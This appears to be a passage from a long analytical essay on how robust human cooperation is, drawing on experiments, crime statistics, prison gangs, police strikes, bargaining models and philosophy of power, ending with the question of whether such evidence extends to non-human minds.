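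Organised crime explains part of the high homicide rate in the Americas. It accounted for half of homicides there and 22% worldwide. Without these killings, the rate would be about 7.5 in the Americas and about 4.5 worldwide, so the Americas would still have a higher homicide rate than the world as a whole.

### Are the mechanisms fragile, or are the conditions different?

These differences might mean that cooperation mechanisms are fragile. The option to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston but had no effect in Athens, though the students played the same game for the same stakes. The differences might also mean that people everywhere respond to their circumstances in much the same way, but face different circumstances.

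Some evidence suggests that the effect of punishment depends on circumstances. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in a part of southern Europe where antisocial punishment is common. Punishment did harm in the usual public goods game. The experimenters then changed one rule so that the smallest contribution in the group determined what everyone received, which meant that players who held back also reduced their own return. Under this rule, the option to punish raised contributions substantially, and participants punished each other less. The culture was the same in both games, so culture alone cannot have made punishment fail.

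Behaviour can also differ within one society. In the ultimatum game, Hadza in a large camp offered an average of 40%, while those in small camps offered 27%. Homicide can rise quickly when gangs compete, as it has in Ecuador and Haiti. A country's moral beliefs are unlikely to change that fast, so a sudden rise probably reflects what a small number of people have to gain and what they can get away with.

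But circumstances do not explain everything. The Quichua and the Achuar both garden in the forests of Ecuador, and Henrich and colleagues ranked them almost equally on markets and gains from cooperation. Yet the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. Some of that gap may be chance, since each group had only about 15 pairs. The students in the 16 cities all played under the same rules and incentives, so they must have brought the differences with them, as expectations or habits if not as values.

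Molho and colleagues describe two possible sources of such differences. All humans may share a psychology that responds to local conditions, or societies may have developed different systems of enforcement through cultural evolution. Studying people who move abroad could help distinguish these explanations. If migrants respond mainly to local conditions, they should soon behave like their new neighbours, whereas learned habits of enforcement should last for years and perhaps pass to their children.

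Either way, peer punishment is not robust, since it works in some conditions and fails in others. A student in Athens who stops contributing because contributors get punished is responding sensibly, but the group still fails to cooperate. The results count less against the tolerance claim, which is about differences in objectives. Herrmann and colleagues did not measure what their students ultimately wanted, and the students in every city played for money. Their results show that punishment can fail among people with broadly similar aims if they punish contributors. This tended to happen more in countries with weaker police and courts.

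## What happens when conscience or enforcement is missing?

Most people obey basic prohibitions for at least a few days when the police stop working. Many people with very little conscience also obey them, probably because breaking them would do them too much harm. Conscience and enforcement can therefore partly replace each other. But without enforcement, a few people can do enough damage to close a city's schools, shops and buses, especially where armed gangs are already competing.

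### People with little conscience

Psychopathy is a personality disorder. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described its main features as shallow emotions, a lack of remorse or shame, and an inability to love, all behind a normal and often charming exterior. Cleckley thought that some people with psychopathy never commit a crime. The standard test, Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), puts more weight on criminal behaviour. Hare developed it with prisoners, and some of its 20 items concern juvenile delinquency, breaches of parole and the variety of a person's crimes. An assessor interviews the person, reads their case files and scores each item, for a total between 0 and 40. A score of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy.

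*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and compared the results with earlier figures for offenders.

| Group | Test | Share with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| General population | All tests | 4.5% |
| General population | PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% |
| General population | Other tests | 5.4% |
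| Female prisoners, North America | PCL-R | 10.3% |
| Male prisoners, North America | PCL-R | 15.7% |
| Homicide offenders | PCL-R | 27.8% |

Estimates of how common psychopathy is in the general population are very uncertain. Individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%, and the 95% range for the PCL-R figure runs from 0% to 3.7%. Estimates depend as much on who is sampled as on which test is used. The average was 1.9% in samples of the wider community, 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among employees of certain organisations. Seven of the 16 samples were of students, so the 4.5% figure is probably too high for the population as a whole. Much of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is an extreme of normal personality, in which case any count depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

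Because the PCL-R counts past crimes, it exaggerates the link between psychopathy and crime. Someone who feels no remorse but has never broken the law scores zero on the criminal items and may stay below the cutoff of 30. Even so, most people who meet the PCL-R's definition of psychopathy are probably not in prison. If a country imprisons 0.5% of its adults, and 15% of prisoners and 1.2% of everyone else have psychopathy, then only about 6% of people with psychopathy are in prison. Some of the others will have been in prison before or committed crimes that nobody discovered, but researchers also recognise "integrated" psychopaths, who are neither violent nor criminal.

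These people may obey the law because they have something to lose. As in the example of the sheds, even someone who doesn't care about other people's interests has reason to be honest if future dealings matter enough. A manager who feels no sympathy for anyone may still want to keep a salary and a good reputation. Cleckley also listed a failure to follow any life plan among the signs of psychopathy, and someone without a plan would care much less about future losses. The people with psychopathy who stay out of trouble may therefore be the more patient ones, or those with better prospects.

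If so, law-abiding people with psychopathy are good evidence for the tolerance claim, because incentives keep them within the law even though they have little conscience. But a clean criminal record does not show that someone keeps all the basic prohibitions. Cleckley expected even these people to be deceitful, and deception that breaks no law does not appear on a criminal record. They also live among police officers, judges and witnesses, most of whom have a conscience, and nobody has observed a whole society without one, like Kant's nation of devils.

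### The 1% with most of the violent convictions

A small number of people commit a large share of recorded violence. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime convictions* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) followed 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 through the country's crime register for 1973 to 2004. It counted offences including assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide, but not sexual crimes.

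| Violent convictions | People | Share of population | Share of violent convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300,123 | 96.1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

The last two groups make up the 1% in the title. The Swedish researchers defined this 1% by number of convictions and did not measure psychopathy, so it is not the same group as the 1.2% of adults who have psychopathy according to the PCL-R. About 10% of the persistent offenders had been diagnosed in hospital with a personality disorder, and 35% with alcohol or drug abuse. Hospital records miss many cases, but they suggest that a lack of conscience is only one of several reasons for repeated violence.

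Kansas City had a similar pattern for all kinds of crime. Sherman (1992), in *Attacking Crime*, reports that 2.7% of the people who used the city accounted for more than 60% of arrests in 1990. Arrest figures may exaggerate how concentrated crime is if the police find it easier to catch people they already know.

The people with 11 or more violent convictions averaged 16.5, so the threat of another conviction evidently did not stop them. If every offender had stopped after a third conviction, there would have been 32% fewer violent convictions. Sweden was still peaceful by world standards, partly because so few people behaved like this, and partly because prison keeps offenders from robbing people outside it, even if they want to and have little fear of punishment.

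### How prisoners enforce deals

Prisons bring together people who have broken the basic prohibitions, and psychopathy is roughly ten times as common there as outside. Prisoners nevertheless trade drugs and other contraband, often on credit, though no court will enforce their debts. Skarbek argues in *The Social Order of the Underworld* that prison gangs form to make this trade possible by regulating the market and settling disputes.

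Prisoners need gangs mainly when the prison population is too large to rely on gossip. Skarbek (2016), in *Covenants without the Sword?*, compares prisons around the world and argues that prisoners create their own institutions when officials do not govern well enough. The size and make-up of the prison population then determine whether they rely on informal methods, such as ostracism, or on more centralised ones. Suppose 150 people know how reliable a given prisoner is. In a prison of 200, about three-quarters of the people he might deal with know his record. In a prison of 3,000, only one in 20 do, far below the one-third needed to make helping worthwhile in the earlier reputation example.

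*Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* describes how prisoners enforce agreements by making each gang answerable for its members. Suppose Dov buys tobacco worth 10 points on credit from Chen, who belongs to another gang, and refuses to pay. If Chen's gang stops trading with Dov's, Dov's gang loses 100 points a week, so its leaders do better to pay the 10 points and punish Dov. Chen only needs to know which gang Dov belongs to, and neither Dov nor his leaders need to think that cheating is wrong.

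A prison gang can also use the threat of violence in prison against people outside it. The Mexican Mafia, in the United States, can take a share of street dealers' profits because the dealers expect to go to jail one day, and the gang could hurt them there. In return, it enforces deals between dealers, protects their property and judges their disputes.

Some gangs have formal institutions. Mancha's *When the State steps down* (2022) describes Guardiões do Estado, a gang that prisoners founded in the Brazilian state of Ceará in 2016. It has three councils of 13 members each, one of which tries members who break the gang's rules or fail to pay their fees. State investigators estimated that almost 20,000 prisoners had joined, about 70% of the state's prisoners. Prisoners can also organise more democratically. LSE's *When Inmates Make the Rules* (2017) reports that where officials fail to govern,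 prisoners often set up elaborate associations and try to reach consensus.

Gangs provide only limited order. They may reduce fights over debts by threatening violence, but they can use the same power to extort money or start a war. Lessing (2017), in *Counterproductive Punishment*, argues that prison gangs in the Americas sometimes restrain violence and sometimes organise it, which gives them leverage over governments. Longer sentences and more arrests can make these gangs stronger, because more people on the street then expect to end up in prison under their control.

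Agreements between gangs can also break down. Brazil's two largest gangs had long agreed not to attack each other, but the agreement collapsed in 2016. In Fortaleza, Ceará's capital, homicides then rose by 32% in the districts that rival gangs disputed.

Prisons therefore give the tolerance claim some support, because they show that people with little respect for the law can make and enforce agreements. They are a weaker test of how well cooperation works among people with unusual goals, because most prisoners want familiar things, such as safety, drugs, money and an early release. The state also still feeds them and guards the walls.

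### When the police go on strike

On 7 October 1969, Montreal's 3,800 police officers stopped work over pay. The morning shift should have started at 8 a.m., and by 11:20 the first bank had been robbed, according to Time's *City Without Cops*. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* counts seven bank robberies, more than 30 armed hold-ups and more than 450 break-ins that day. In the evening, crowds looted over 100 shops. A provincial police officer died, and a householder shot a burglar dead. The police returned soon after midnight, when an emergency law required them to.

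These figures do not show how much crime the strike caused, because neither account includes the number of break-ins in Montreal on an ordinary day. The city already had Canada's highest homicide rate and a series of armed bank robberies, and separatists had been setting off bombs there for years. Firefighters had stopped work too. The riot grew out of a taxi drivers' protest against a limousine company's airport monopoly. Some police were still present, since about 25 provincial officers tried to control a crowd of up to 800.

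Most people in Montreal did not take part. Time blamed most of the damage on a fairly small group of thugs, militant students and separatists, and said that other opportunists joined in only after the looting had begun. Ordinary citizens mainly enjoyed themselves by driving through red lights. The Montreal Gazette, as quoted by the John Locke Foundation, described hundreds of looters and thousands of onlookers.

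A much longer strike in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo had deadlier results. Bachett and Caruso (2025), in *Greves policiais*, reconstruct it from news reports and interviews. On Friday 3 February 2017, eight wives of military police officers blocked the gate of a police post to demand better pay for their husbands. (Brazil's military police patrol the streets, while its civil police investigate crimes.) The protest spread to most of the state the next day. The civil police union counted 8 homicides on Saturday, 17 on Sunday and 43 on Monday. That Monday, people also looted shops in several towns, and the police unit for vehicle theft recorded 200 cases in 24 hours. Schools, shops and health centres closed, and buses stopped running.

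The strike lasted 22 days, and official and union counts of homicides during it range from 210 to 224. The size of the increase is unclear because Bachett and Caruso give two conflicting baselines. They put the normal average at six homicides a day, or about 132 in 22 days, which would mean an increase of 59% to 70%. But they also say that Monday's 43 homicides were half the number expected for the whole month, which implies an average of only about three a day. On that basis, homicides more than tripled.

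The delay before Monday suggests that both the sight of patrols and the belief that police will come when called deter people. Bachett and Caruso argue that this belief collapsed only after people had seen and shared enough evidence that nobody was responding. But striking police may have done some of the killing themselves. Residents of poor districts said that a death squad was carrying out executions, and suspected that it had links to the strikers.

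Mancha's study of 29 military police strikes in Brazil between 2000 and 2019 gives a better estimate of the usual effect. It compared daily homicides in states with and without a strike, and found 45% more homicides on strike days, rising to about 65% more on the second and third days after a strike began. Homicides had not been rising beforehand, and traffic deaths did not change, so the strikes probably caused the increase. The 194 strikes by civil police had no clear effect, which suggests that the loss of patrols mattered most.

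Gangs seem to have been responsible for much of this. During a strike in Fortaleza in 2020, suspected gang members made up about 70% of the additional homicide victims in the districts that rival gangs disputed. A strike there in 2011, when a single gang dominated, had a smaller effect. Mancha explains this as a problem of trust. When the police leave, attacking becomes easier for both gangs. Each may prefer peace, but neither can rely on the other's promise to keep it, so each has a reason to attack first.

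Police strikes elsewhere have often had little effect on crime. *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) found no significant or systematic change in reported burglary, robbery, larceny or car theft during strikes in 11 US cities. But supervisors, reserves and state police often filled in for the strikers, and victims may report fewer crimes during a strike. *1976 Police Strike in Finland* (Makinen and Takala, 1980) used records from outside the police and found only a small increase in violence, property crime and public disturbances. It suggested several reasons, including a stable society, the absence of organised crime and very cold weather.

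Disasters can also put the police out of action. From the 1960s, the American sociologists Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes compared natural disasters with urban riots. They found that looting after disasters was rare and secretive, and that other residents condemned it, while looting in riots was often open and had local support. But people on the island of St Croix looted on a huge scale after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Quarantelli linked this to the island's inequality, existing crime and gangs, and ineffective police.

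Conscience is probably one reason most people do not loot after a flood, but they also share an urgent problem with their neighbours, expect to go on living together afterwards, and expect the police to return within days. Disasters and strikes therefore show how people behave during a short break in enforcement, but are much weaker evidence of what they would do if enforcement ended for good.

### Following a rule without a penalty

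In the traffic-light experiment described earlier, most people followed a costly and pointless rule that nobody enforced. To test how much this depends on what other people do, Gächter and colleagues asked 159 participants whether they would wait at the red light if almost nobody else did, if almost everybody did, and in three cases in between. Of these, 20% would wait in every case, 34% would never wait, and 31% would wait only if enough others did. The remaining 15% gave answers with no clear pattern.

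In another version, people first saw recordings of up to six earlier participants. Of those who saw nobody else, 77% waited. Seeing a single rule-breaker in a group of at least two lowered this by about eight percentage points, but 55% still waited after seeing six people who all broke the rule. A related study, *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025), also found that seeing others break rules makes people break them more often.

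The first set of answers gives a rough idea of how far rule-following would fall if people kept reacting to one another. On average, 28.5% of participants said they would wait if at most a fifth of the others did, and 56% if more than four-fifths did. If *x* is the share of others who wait, a straight line through the middle of those two ranges gives

share who wait = 0.25 + 0.34*x*.

If 60% wait at first, about 46% will wait the next time, then 41%, and the share will settle at around 38%. This may be too pessimistic, since more people than that waited in the version with recordings. Either way, many people keep following the rule after it has lost majority support, because some of them follow it whatever others do.

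The researchers then added reasons to obey, one at a time, in experiments with 4,045 new participants.

| Situation | Share who followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Breaking the rule harms nobody and has no penalty | 55% |
| Breaking it also cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| Donation at stake, with a 10% chance of losing all one's money | 62% |
| Donation at stake, with a 90% chance of losing all one's money | 78% |

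The weak penalty made almost no difference because ignoring the light still earned more on average than waiting. Suppose someone can finish with 16 money units by ignoring the light and 8 by waiting. With a 10% chance of losing everything, ignoring the light is worth 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 units on average. With a 90% chance, it is worth only 1.6. Even with the 90% chance, 22% of people broke the rule, and about 6% said they would break it whatever others did.

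Even without a penalty, more than half of the people followed the rule to wait at a light on a screen. The strong penalty persuaded many who would not have followed it out of respect alone. But people could gain only a little money by breaking the rule, so someone who followed it might still steal a car if the police were on strike.

### How many people can ignore the rules?

Law-abiding people with psychopathy suggest that incentives can replace conscience in individuals. Incentives can do the same even in large groups of prisoners, though gang rule is a violent and unreliable substitute for a state. Conscience and habit can keep most people law-abiding without police for a short time, as in Finland, but the remaining few can do great harm when they have guns and rivals. Of these cases, the disputed districts of Fortaleza came closest to having both weak conscience and weak enforcement,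 and they were among the deadliest.

None of these studies found a general share of unresponsive people at which cooperation fails. Sweden coped with 1% of its people repeatedly committing violent crimes, and markets can still work in prisons where about 15% of the men have psychopathy. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, one selfish player in four was enough to make cooperation fail unless the others could punish cheaply. In Espírito Santo, Monday's 43 homicides required very few killers in a state of about 4 million people, but they helped shut down much of ordinary life.

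The threshold probably depends on how many offenders the police can handle at once. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 10 steal every day whatever the risk. A theft gains the thief 3 points, and the police can catch up to 10 thieves a day, each of whom loses 12 points. If *n* people steal, and *n* is more than 10, each has a 10/*n* chance of getting caught. Theft then pays on average if

3 > 12 × 10/*n*, or *n* > 40.

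With only 10 committed thieves, anyone who joins them will almost certainly get caught, so other selfish people stay honest. If there were more than 40 (4% of the town), every selfish person would gain by joining them.

Now suppose a strike leaves only enough officers to catch two thieves a day. Stealing is then worthwhile if more than eight people do it. The same 10 thieves, 1% of the town, are now enough to make theft worthwhile for everyone else who cares only about points. If 600 people would never steal, up to 400 may now steal. This resembles Time's account of Montreal, where a small group began the looting and opportunists followed.

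## Does cooperation depend on people having similar power?

Most cooperation mechanisms give people a reason to fear those they might wrong, so they work best among people of similar power. People differ widely in their objectives but little in their individual strength, and this similarity in strength may explain much of the cooperation usually credited to the mechanisms. Conquerors and slave-owners have often followed the basic prohibitions among themselves while robbing and killing people who could not stop them. The strong sometimes protect the weak out of kindness, but kindness restrains people much less reliably than fear does.

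### Equal enough to be dangerous

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in strength because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting secretly or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in intelligence, partly because nearly everyone is content with their own share.

Hobbes thought this equality led people into conflict. Two people who want the same field can both hope to get it, and each has reason to attack before the other does. Without a common power to frighten them, they live in a state of war. But nobody is strong enough to win that war for good, so everyone who fears death has a reason to accept rules and someone to enforce them. A person who could defeat all the others together and stay safe afterwards would not have that reason.

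The earlier calculation about Ann and Bilal's weekly dealings also relied on equal power. Ann stayed honest if *δ*, the value to her today of a point next week, was at least 0.5, because Bilal would answer a theft by stealing from her. Suppose she now fits a lock that defeats Bilal with probability *g*, while his own shed stays open. When both steal, she gets 1 point if he gets in and 5 if he doesn't, or 1 + 4*g* on average. Putting this in place of the 1 point she used to get gives

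*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1 − 4*g*) = 0.5/(1 − *g*).

| Chance that Ann's lock stops Bilal (*g*) | Her average payoff when both steal | Lowest *δ* that keeps her honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

Once the lock works more than half the time, Ann does better by stealing every week, no matter how patient she is. Her objectives are the same as before, and only her power has changed.

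Allies can restore the balance, as Hobbes expected. If two neighbours help Bilal, and each of the three has a separate 50% chance of getting past the lock, Ann keeps her tools only one time in eight. She then stays honest if her *δ* is at least 0.57. But this works only if the neighbours are willing to help and Ann has no allies of her own.

### Creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment

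In the section "Of Justice" of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. Only our compassion would keep us from taking whatever we wanted from them.

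Compassion has to be strong to prevent theft on its own. Let *w* again be the weight Ann gives to Bilal's points, and suppose he can never retaliate and the street does not penalize theft. Honesty is worth 3 + 3*w* to her each week and theft is worth 5, so she leaves his shed alone only if *w* is at least 2/3, and she could be fairly generous and still steal. With the street's 3-point penalty, any *w* above −1/3 was enough.

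Hume said that our relation to animals is plainly of this kind. He added that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted Europeans to see their relation to them the same way, and so to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He also said that in many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery. He thought men everywhere were strong enough, when united, to maintain this, but that women could usually break the men's alliance through charm. The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume's imagined creatures can obey orders and resent their position, though they have no part in the conventions that create rights.

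David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends a contractarian theory, in which moral rules are those that rational people would agree to because each of them gains. Gauthier accepted that people gain by cooperating only if their abilities are roughly equal or complement each other, and that a much stronger party may gain more by coercing others. Animals and people with severe disabilities from birth therefore fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

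Gauthier thought a bargain was fair only if people started from a position that nobody had improved by making others worse off, so the strong could not make a bargain fair simply by imposing it. In his example, masters free their slaves in return for a promise to go on serving, which spares the masters the work of coercing them. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves see no reason to keep the promise. This gives masters a reason to doubt such bargains, but not a reason to stop coercing their slaves.

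Critics reply that obligation does not rest on mutual advantage. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) describes two objections. Martha Nussbaum argued that Hume's conditions exclude people with disabilities, women and animals from society. Brian Barry observed that humans could become the weak creatures if they met a species with much better technology. Most people would think it wrong for that species to rob them, even if resistance was hopeless.

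This is a good objection to Gauthier's account of what people owe one another, but it does not show that the strong will meet their obligations. The robustness of cooperation depends on how the strong behave, and a sense of obligation helps only if enough of them act on it.

### Why equals tend to share equally

Bargaining models show how equal power can lead to equal treatment even among selfish people. Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* begins with two people dividing a chocolate cake to which neither has a special claim. In the game, each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any division of the whole cake is a Nash equilibrium, including 90% for one and 10% for the other, so rational choice alone doesn't favour an equal split.

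Skyrms therefore asked which demands would spread through a large population whose members meet at random and copy those who do well. In each generation, the share of people making a demand is multiplied by that demand's average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. *Dynamics of Inequity* (O'Connor, 2025) gives an example with a cake of ten slices.

| Demand | Share of people | Average payoff | Share in the next generation |
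|---|---|---|---|
| 4 slices | 20% | 4.0 | 27.5% |
| 5 slices | 50% | 3.5 | 60.1% |
| 6 slices | 30% | 1.2 | 12.4% |

People who demand 6 do badly because they succeed only against the 20% who demand 4. As those demanding 6 disappear, demanding 5 becomes safer, and eventually everyone does it. But if 60% demand 4, 10% demand 5 and 30% demand 6 at the start, the fair demand of 5 dies out, and the population settles at two-thirds demanding 4 and one-third demanding 6. Both types then average 4 slices, and a newcomer who demanded 5 would average only 3.3.

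An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures that lead to it. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) estimated the size of each basin by running a model from 100,000 random starting mixtures, with ten dimes in place of the cake.

| Final state | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, the rest 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, the rest 7 | 8,801 |
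| Some demand 2, the rest 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, the rest 9 | 38 |

Equal division won 62% of the time here, and between 57% and 63% when the money could be split into larger or smaller units. When 10,000 people on a grid each bargained with their eight nearest neighbours and copied the most successful of them, everybody ended up demanding half in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. A cluster of people who demand half, or 5 dimes, can spread because those inside it always reach a deal with each other. At its edge, someone who demands 6 dimes can collect at most 30 from eight neighbours, while a neighbour who demands 5 collects 35.

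These percentages don't measure the chance that a real society becomes fair, because nobody knows whether real societies started from random mixtures. In *Models and Reality*, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) also doubted that our ancestors had to make simultaneous demands and lost everything if they asked for too much. They pointed out that people can often choose their partners and that a greedy person would look for modest ones, which probably makes unequal outcomes more common.

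A dislike of inequality might spread in a similar way. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* models a population in which some people care only about their own share and others also dislike unequal shares. Pairs bargain repeatedly and learn as they go. The people who dislike inequality do better materially and eventually take over. But in this model, as in the dime model, both bargainers get nothing if they fail to agree, so neither has more power than the other. The models therefore offer an explanation of fairness between people with equal power, but they cannot show that fairness would survive if one side had more.

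### Groups that can tell each other apart

Unequal division becomes much easier to reach when people belong to visibly different groups. Suppose two people divide a cake of ten slices, and both get nothing if they demand more than ten in total. In a single population, unequal demands are wasteful because two people who each demand 6 get nothing, and two who each demand 4 leave slices uneaten. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, explains how a visible difference such as sex or race removes this problem. If some people are green and others yellow, and everyone knows that greens demand 6 from yellows and yellows demand 4 from greens, a green and a yellow never waste any cake. A yellow who asks a green for 5 gets nothing, so no yellow can gain by objecting alone.

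In an early model of this kind, by Axtell, Epstein and Young, the two groups settled on equal division most often but regularly settled on unequal rules. O'Connor argues that inequality is the more likely outcome overall. Bargaining with neighbours does not prevent inequality. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) describes a version on a grid where different areas sometimes settled on different rules.

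The two groups in the basic model have exactly the same power. Adding a difference in power makes one of the unequal outcomes more likely. Let *d* be what a yellow gets if bargaining fails, and let *p* be the share of greens who demand 6 while the rest demand 5. The yellow can get 4 for certain by demanding 4. Demanding 5 brings 5(1 − *p*) + *dp* on average, which is better if

*p* < 1/(5 − *d*).

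A yellow with nothing to fall back on gives way when more than 20% of greens demand 6. If its fallback, *d*, is 3, it gives way only when more than half of greens demand 6, so greens have less chance to learn that demanding 6 works.

*Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2020) found that one powerful person can give their whole group a bargaining advantage. In simulations with ten people in two equal groups, each person remembered the other group's recent demands and chose the best reply to them. Giving one person a better fallback if bargaining failed made their whole group more likely to get the larger share, because members of the other group expected everyone in it to bargain equally hard. Individually powerful people could still get the smaller share if a rule had formed against their group.

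Similar patterns occur in real life. Women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework. O'Connor's essay on her work with Justin Bruner, *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, cites experiments in which car sellers quoted lower opening prices to men than to women, and to white people than to people of colour. The models could explain these patterns, but prejudice could produce the same behaviour without any bargaining convention.

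All of this can happen without anyone breaking a basic prohibition. The yellows accept 4 slices because the alternative is worse, and both groups keep dealing with each other peacefully. So moderate inequality of power may leave cooperation intact but make its terms worse for one side.

### Weapons, conquest and slavery

Weapons may account for some of the equality among humans. In a comment published with the study of 60 societies by Curry and colleagues, the economist Herbert Gintis argues that the strongest male could no longer dominate a group once its members had weapons for hunting. Any man could kill any other, for example while he slept, and a group could punish an offender at much less risk to itself. Leaders then had to rely on persuasion. Gintis draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that hunter-gatherers use ridicule, disobedience,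 expulsion and occasionally execution to restrain people who try to dominate them.

Boehm's examples from living foragers are better evidence than any reconstruction of prehistory, and they fit Hobbes's point about alliances. Weapons may have mattered less than alliances. Chimpanzees have none of these weapons, yet groups of males occasionally kill a male who used to dominate them. Weapons also produce equality only when everyone can get them, which is true of a spear that one person can make in a day but not of a warship.

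Rules between groups have often broken down when one side was much stronger. In 416 BC, an Athenian fleet demanded the surrender of Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in Athens's war with Sparta. In Thucydides's account, the islanders appealed to justice, and the Athenians replied that it applies only between equals in power. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children, though Athens had laws against murder and theft at home.

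O'Connor describes a similar pattern using the work of the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that European colonial powers had a "racial contract" among white people that excluded everyone else. Countries that proclaimed liberal rights enslaved and killed people they denied those rights. O'Connor notes that models of free bargaining do not capture this history, because the colonised could not choose whether to take part.

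Slavery also shows that people of similar physical strength can have very unequal power. An enslaved man was usually as strong as his owner and could have killed him in his sleep, unlike Hume's helpless creature. Owners kept control by cooperating with one another, through patrols, courts and armies, and by preventing slaves from doing the same. The mechanisms that kept peace among owners also helped them exploit the people they enslaved. When enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue organised in 1791, they began a revolt that ended slavery there and created the state of Haiti.

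Most of the support for the tolerance claim comes from dealings within groups, where people are about equally able to hurt each other and to find allies. Even in a modern state, where the government could easily crush any single citizen, leaders depend on the many people who make up that government. A president who wants to rob a citizen needs police officers to do it and judges to allow it, so even a very powerful president has something to fear if those people might refuse.

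### Who protects the weak?

Adults almost everywhere care for infants, who cannot fight back, so fear is not the only restraint on how people treat each other. Kin selection explains much of this care, and an infant also has relatives who would retaliate against a stranger who harmed it. Infants are less reliably protected when the danger comes from their own family. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) mentions infanticide among practices that some cultures find abhorrent and others treat as normal.

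Severely disabled adults are a harder case for the view that only power matters, because they may never repay the care they need. *Survival against the odds* (Tilley and Oxenham, 2011) describes the skeleton of a young man who lived in northern Vietnam about 4,000 years ago. He was paralysed from the waist down and had little use of his arms, yet he survived for around ten years, which would have been impossible without constant help. His carers may have been relatives, and one skeleton cannot show how common such care was. People have also withdrawn this protection, as when Nazi Germany murdered at least 200,000 disabled people, many of whom had been living in institutions that were supposed to look after them.

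Animals come closest to Hume's imagined creatures, since they cannot organise and very few people retaliate on their behalf. Many countries punish cruelty to them, which supports Hume's view that compassion restrains people to some extent. But people also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. In another comment on the study by Curry and colleagues, Smith and Kurzban say that India's norm against killing cows persists even when it leaves people hungry. If so, people will sometimes accept serious hardship to protect a powerless creature. However, this norm rests on a religious belief about cows and does not protect goats or chickens.

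Zagorac reaches a similar judgement about what Hume calls "humanity", our concern for others' happiness. We can feel it for anyone whose suffering we notice, but in practice we act mainly for those close to us. Zagorac concludes that humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow", and that the vulnerable need better protection.

Britain's campaign against slavery is probably the strongest evidence that a powerful country will pay to protect people who cannot force it to. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and the navy spent decades intercepting other countries' slave ships. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimated that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign and nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, around 40% of a year's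 government spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Self-interest does not easily explain sacrifices of this size. However, enslaved people had shown their resentment, most recently in a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831, which made slavery look more dangerous to keep. Kaufmann and Pape also stress that Parliament was divided, so governments needed the religious campaigners' votes. The campaigners acted from conviction, but they succeeded partly because they had power to use on behalf of people who had little. By then Britain had been trading in slaves for more than two centuries.

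## Does the evidence extend to minds unlike ours?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from humans. Britain's slave traders and the campaigners who stopped them wanted very different things, but they had the same kind of brain, and almost all grew up in families, feared death and cared what other people thought. A mechanism that depends on such shared features could work in every human society and still fail among minds that lack them. It therefore matters how much of the range of possible objectives humans cover.

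### Why human minds share a design

People differ in thousands of genetic details, yet they may all have the same basic mental machinery. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that this follows from the way sexual reproduction shuffles genes. Building a womb takes thousands of genes working together, and Tooby and Cosmides thought the mental machinery for jealousy or cooperation was complex too. A child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If only some people carried the genes for a complex feature, most of their children would get an incomplete set, so the feature can last only if nearly everyone carries nearly all the genes for it.

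The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) with a feature that needs six genes. If 10% of people carry each gene, independently of the others, only one person in a million has all six. In general, if a share *p* of people carry each of *n* independent genes, a share *pⁿ* have all of them.

| Share of people who carry each gene | Have all 6 genes | Have all 100 genes |
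|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% | Practically nobody |
| 50% | 1.6% | Practically nobody |
| 90% | 53% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |

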